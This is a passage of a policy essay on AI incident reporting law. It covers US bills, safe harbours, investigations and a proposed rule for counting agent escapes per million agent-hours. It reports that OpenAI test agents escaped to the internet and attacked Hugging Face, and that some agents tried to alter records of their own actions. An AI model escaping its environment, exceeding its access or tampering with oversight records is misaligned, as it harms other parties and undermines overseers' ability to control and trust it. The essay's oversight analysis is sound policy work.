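The FRONTIER Act's definitions do not explain "loss of control", so in May OpenAI could have argued that it still controlled agents that had reached the internet, because it could switch them off. The bill also lets the Under Secretary raise the computing threshold but not lower it, which will matter if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing.

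The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) gives a maximum fine of $1 million per violation per day, so a report 30 days late could bring a fine of up to $30 million. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and enforce the reporting requirement themselves. State enforcement would help if federal officials enforced the requirement as weakly as the FDA has enforced the reporting of clinical trial results.

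In return, states could not impose their own reporting requirements for frontier AI incidents, and the summary lists the laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. Rep. Obernolte's office presents a single national standard as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. But if the federal threshold proved too high, no state could set a lower one.

Neither bill has come to a vote. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists no sponsor for Moran's bill besides Moran, and no action since it was referred to a committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act. Democrats then won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require more incident reporting and to override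 only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Both bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

Senators have been negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would make AI companies legally responsible for taking care to prevent harm, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

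### Near misses and internal testing

Near misses are worth reporting because they are much more common than disasters. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and less than 1% caused major harm. A law that covered only major harm would have missed more than 99% of these incidents. AI incidents may not follow the same proportions, but the few that have become public this year mostly hurt nobody.

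The main objection comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* argues that developers should share near misses through voluntary channels, and that governments should require reports only of events above a precise threshold. Under a broader requirement, trivial reports could hide serious ones, and companies might share less with one another for fear of triggering a legal duty to report.

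Voluntary reporting has worked well in American aviation, where NASA's system has received over two million reports. Pilots have a personal reason to report, because doing so can save their licence. When the Federal Railroad Administration copied the system, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim expect AI developers to be hard to recruit too, since they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information.

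*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes combining mandatory and voluntary reporting. Government agencies, companies and non-profits would run their own systems but describe incidents in the same way, so that analysts could combine the data. A law could follow this model by requiring a report when an agent escaped and accepting voluntary reports of failed attempts. If all reporting were voluntary, OpenAI would still decide whether to report the May warnings.

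The wording of a reporting law has to leave little room for evasion. Wei and Heim describe research by Kesari on American states that required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. Identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1%, which is some evidence that mandatory reporting can reduce harm. But some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. When states closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

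Some proposals still cover only models that a developer has released. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) compares frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, and recommends mandatory reporting after deployment. This requirement would probably not have covered the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which happened during an internal test. Arnold and Llerena argue that the models developers use internally will often be more capable than the public ones and have fewer safeguards.

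Including tests creates the problem California had with driverless cars, where the most cautious company could look the worst. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting developers combine and anonymise their reports, so that nobody punishes a company for finding more problems. They also warn against tying a reporting duty to risk assessments unless the law sets a minimum standard for them, because a developer could otherwise avoid the duty by assessing less.

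### Who should receive the reports

Mandatory reports usually go to regulators, because regulators can enforce the duty to report. Wei and Heim point out two drawbacks. Companies trust a recipient more if it can't punish them, which is why NASA runs the American aviation incident reporting system. A regulator may also prefer not to hear about incidents that make its own work look bad.

Under the FRONTIER Act, reports would go to an official in the Commerce Department, whose Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only after a new finding. The threshold for such an order is high, so most near misses would not lead to one. A developer's lawyers would still ask whether its report could help the government suspend its model. Denmark's aviation regulator also received reports and enforced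 the rules, but Danish law protected pilots from punishment. Trahan's summary includes no similar protection.

Arnold and Llerena think that reports will be of little use if they stay in a state agency with no power to act on them. They want states to pass information to federal officials, who have more expertise in national security, and they criticise state laws that restrict the sharing of internal risk assessments. They add that the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to share confidential information with other countries under an agreement, so a report to the Commission could also help American officials.

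More recipients can also mean more paperwork. In the US, 22 federal agencies impose at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements, some of which are duplicates. Wei and Heim contrast this with the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of chemical spills, rail accidents and other events and forwards each to the right agency. AI developers could likewise file one report, which the recipient would send to the states, federal agencies and foreign governments entitled to it.

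### Protection for those who report

GovAI wants governments to try out safe harbours that encourage early and candid reports. Earlier, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposed protecting companies from legal liability arising from their reports. For a voluntary reporting scheme, it suggests that developers pay a deposit, refunded in stages if they take part in good faith. Officials could then withhold a refund instead of going to court for a fine, though they would still have to judge whether a company had acted in good faith.

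Fear of liability seems to discourage reports. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Doctors may not act as they say they would, but Danish controllers reported more once the law protected them.

Careless companies could use a safe harbour to escape responsibility. The law can limit this by protecting developers only when an event has harmed nobody outside the company, as Denmark did by excluding accidents. OpenAI would then have had no protection for the attack on Hugging Face, which harmed another company, but it could have reported the May warnings without risking a fine for them. The protection should also cover only penalties for the reported event, so that a developer could still face action over a false report or a fault it had promised to fix.

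### Independent investigations and the records they need

A short report rarely explains why an incident happened. In July, Arnold and Llerena listed questions that OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face attack had left open. They asked how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how OpenAI detected the attack and whether similar incidents had happened before. The outside investigation in August answered some of the questions about the agents but few of those about the company.

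GovAI proposes making independent investigations compulsory after sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It notes that even the EU doesn't require them. One model in the United States is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but does not regulate the companies involved. Wei and Heim report that companies cooperate partly because doing so gives them access to information about the crash.

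Members of Congress have proposed a weaker substitute. The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Moran co-chairs, plans to assess the causes of AI incidents using its members' contacts in industry, government and intelligence, according to Lau and colleagues. These contacts may produce answers quickly, but a company can stop talking to the caucus at any time.

The FRONTIER Act would give outsiders stronger access. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" and let it see unredacted records at any time. If the organisation concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The developer would choose and retain the organisation, so the organisation would have a reason to keep its client happy. The bill includes conflict-of-interest rules and a yearly GAO review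 meant to counter this. The organisations would judge a developer's safeguards in general, which is different from finding out why a particular agent escaped.

Investigators need records, but Wei and Heim warn that companies afraid of lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer of them. Requiring companies to report may therefore achieve little unless they must also preserve evidence. Keeping every record would be expensive, given how much OpenAI had to search. A law could require companies to keep the most useful records, such as network connections, commands and security alerts, for a long period and the rest for a shorter one.

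Developers should keep these records on systems the agents can't reach, so that the agents can't edit them. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) warns that training can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that there is no reliable scientific method for minimising this. The warning is realistic, since some agents in OpenAI's test looked for ways to alter records of their own actions.

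### Fixing faults, sharing lessons and publishing results

None of the three state laws requires the recipient of a report to check that the developer has fixed the fault. GovAI wants developers to write a plan for fixing each fault, officials to follow up, and the whole industry to hear the lessons. Naviair already does something similar for Danish air traffic controllers.

Developers already share some information under a voluntary agreement that the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats from outsiders and dangerous capabilities, and members may use what they learn only for safety and security. The forum says that the agreement has led to concrete improvements, but its brief gives no examples.

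The agreement can't help with incidents that nobody has noticed. According to Matias and Zhang, the attack on Hugging Face prompted other developers to look for similar cases, and they quickly found some they had missed. One company's disclosure thus helped its competitors find their own problems, which is a good argument for sharing lessons beyond the reporting company.

Arnold and Llerena also want the public to see more, because outside experts helped make sense of the attack once OpenAI had described it. Publishing the details of an escape could help criminals copy it, but the recipient of the report could wait until developers had fixed the fault and then publish the cause without the technical method.

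### The case for narrow duties

Companies have legitimate reasons to want a short list of reportable events. The Frontier Model Forum stresses that a government may be able to receive reports but not act on them, and that it should hire and train staff as it creates the reporting requirement. The Forum also objects to deadlines that assume a company has already found the cause of an incident, because they lead to hasty and unreliable reports.

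The deadline is the easiest of these problems to solve. A developer can send a brief notice first and a full report later. EU rules already allow this, and Moran's bill would too.

The number of reports depends on the threshold. If six developers each had 80 incidents in a year, the number Bonta alleges for OpenAI, the recipient would get 480 reports, about two per working day. That is far fewer than Denmark's aviation regulator received, though the Danish backlog shows that a country can collect more reports than its officials can use. If the law also covered every attempt that a security system blocked, AI developers could probably file thousands of reports a day.

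Reports may also contain trade secrets, and a government database of weaknesses in AI systems would attract hackers. The government can reduce both risks by holding only a summary and leaving the technical evidence with the developer. This only works if the developer has a duty to keep the evidence and investigators have a legal right to enter its premises and examine it. A developer that objects both to handing over the evidence and to these conditions is asking the government to trust its summary, as NHTSA trusted Cruise's.

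### What companies have agreed to

Developers' support for reporting depends on the measure, the recipient and the consequences. The Frontier Model Forum's members accept a measure that is precise, covers serious events and takes account of their advice. They prefer to share information about near misses with one another or with governments of their choice. The forum warns that companies will share less if they expect penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage.

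Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told a conference that large AI developers and safety advocates both already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits. He wants Congress to pass Obernolte's legislation, so he has a reason to emphasise agreement. His list also leaves out the more contentious parts of the FRONTIER Act, such as daily fines and orders to suspend a model.

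The federal law that OpenAI and Anthropic want could replace several state laws, which is part of its appeal. Trahan's new version would leave stricter state laws in force, so companies' reactions to it should show how much of their support depends on getting rid of those laws.

American oil and gas companies supported greenhouse gas reporting but opposed the method that would have revealed more of their methane emissions. The best test of OpenAI's call to strengthen SB 53 is therefore whether the company would accept a lower threshold, a right for officials to examine its records, and penalties for late reports.

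### A rule for an agent that escapes without causing harm

Suppose an AI agent in a test finds a way onto the open internet, looks at a few public websites and does no damage. SB 53 probably wouldn't require a report. The rule below would, and each part of it is based on a success or failure in an earlier case.

| Part | Rule | Earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Within five working days, officials decide whether to warn other developers, request a fix or investigate | Head Start collected scores without deciding how to use them |
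| Recipient | A technical agency that can't fine developers; a separate regulator enforces the duty to report | American pilots trusted NASA more than the FAA |
| Trigger | An agent in training, testing or internal use reaches a network, account or computer that its operator had not authorised | California's disengagement rule relied on companies' judgement of what was necessary |
| Deadline | A notice within 72 hours and a full report within 30 days | NHTSA gave up its one-day deadline because it rarely read reports that quickly |
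| Exposure measure | Agent-hours every quarter, by model and type of environment | NHTSA publishes crashes without mileage |
| Check | Protected records, random inspections and planted escapes | New York audited the records behind surgeons' death rates |
| Protection | No penalty for a harmless escape that the developer reports on time and fixes | Denmark protected pilots who reported |
| Publication | Anonymised causes and fixes within three months; a public list of who filed each quarter | Missing clinical trial results are visible on a public register |

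The trigger does not mention deception, loss of control or catastrophic risk, so a developer does not have to decide whether an incident involved any of them before reporting it. It also excludes attempts that the security system blocked. No report is due if an agent escapes into a fake internet that the developer built as a test, because the agent has reached only what the developer authorised.

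The 72 hours would start when an employee confirmed the unauthorised access, or seven days after the first automatic alert if nobody had ruled it out by then. Without the second condition, a developer could delay its deadline by leaving alerts unread.

Developers would have to file the quarterly figures even if they had no escapes to report, much as NHTSA required of driverless car companies until 2025. Missing figures would be as easy to spot as a missing trial result, and the regulator could automatically fine the developer for each day they were late. The FDA's experience suggests that a large fine is less effective than its size implies when officials can choose whether to impose it.

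### Counting escapes per million agent-hours

Agent-hours do for escapes what mileage does for crashes. One agent running for an hour is one agent-hour, so 1,000 agents running for six weeks produce about a million. The rate is:

escapes per million agent-hours = (escapes ÷ agent-hours) × 1,000,000

Developers also differ in the share of escapes they notice. Inspectors can estimate that share by planting harmless simulated escapes in a developer's systems and counting how many its staff find. Dividing the number of reported escapes by that share gives a rough estimate of the true number.

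| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Escapes reported | 12 | 3 |
| Agent-hours | 40 million | 2 million |
| Reported rate per million agent-hours | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Planted escapes found | 80% | 30% |
| Estimated escapes | 15 | 10 |
| Estimated rate per million agent-hours | 0.4 | 5 |

Developer B reported a quarter as many escapes, but its estimated rate is about 13 times as high. The estimate assumes that planted escapes are as easy to notice as real ones and that developers report all the escapes they find. It is also imprecise, because three reported events are compatible with a long-run average of roughly 0.6 to 8.8. Even before correcting for detection, developer B's rate could be from 0.3 to 4.4.

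The sponsors' summaries of the two House bills don't mention an exposure measure for AI agents. A bill on driverless cars offers a template. congress.wiki's *AV Safety Data Act* describes monthly reports of miles driven, broken down by car model, software version, road type and location. The equivalent breakdown for agents would be by AI model and kind of environment, because an agent with hacking tools in a security test has far more opportunity to escape than one that summarises documents.

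Agent-hours have flaws too. A faster agent does more in an hour, so developers might also have to report the number of commands their agents issue. The rule must also define how to count incidents that involve many agents. If 700 agents escape through the same vulnerability, counting 700 incidents would distort the totals, so the developer should report one incident and give the number of agents. A company's total agent-hours could reveal its plans to competitors, which is a reason to publish only the industry total. The recipient of the reports could still compare companies.

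### How the rule would have worked in 2026

This rule would have required OpenAI to report the unauthorised internet access that its staff noticed in May. Officials would then have had to decide whether to ask for a fix or warn other developers. If warned, those developers could have checked their own test environments weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

The rule would not cover agents that run outside a developer's systems. Matias and Zhang cite June 2026 research from the University of Toronto in which a worm, a program that spreads itself between computers, used models that anyone can download. A developer can't see what such a model does once people have downloaded it. Many agents also run on models that fall below the computing-power threshold in New York's law. Matias and Zhang would instead judge risk by how independently an agent acts, which tools it can use and where it operates,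 and would collect reports from businesses throughout the supply chain.

Those businesses are often the first to hear of a problem. In a European Commission survey cited by Wei and Heim, consumers whose products had gone wrong told the shop or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. A small company that sells an AI agent may therefore receive the complaint, while the frontier developer has the staff to investigate it. Matias and Zhang recommend common standards for describing incidents and systems that make reporting cheap. A small company could then pass on a complaint without hiring compliance staff like those large drug companies use to report their trials.
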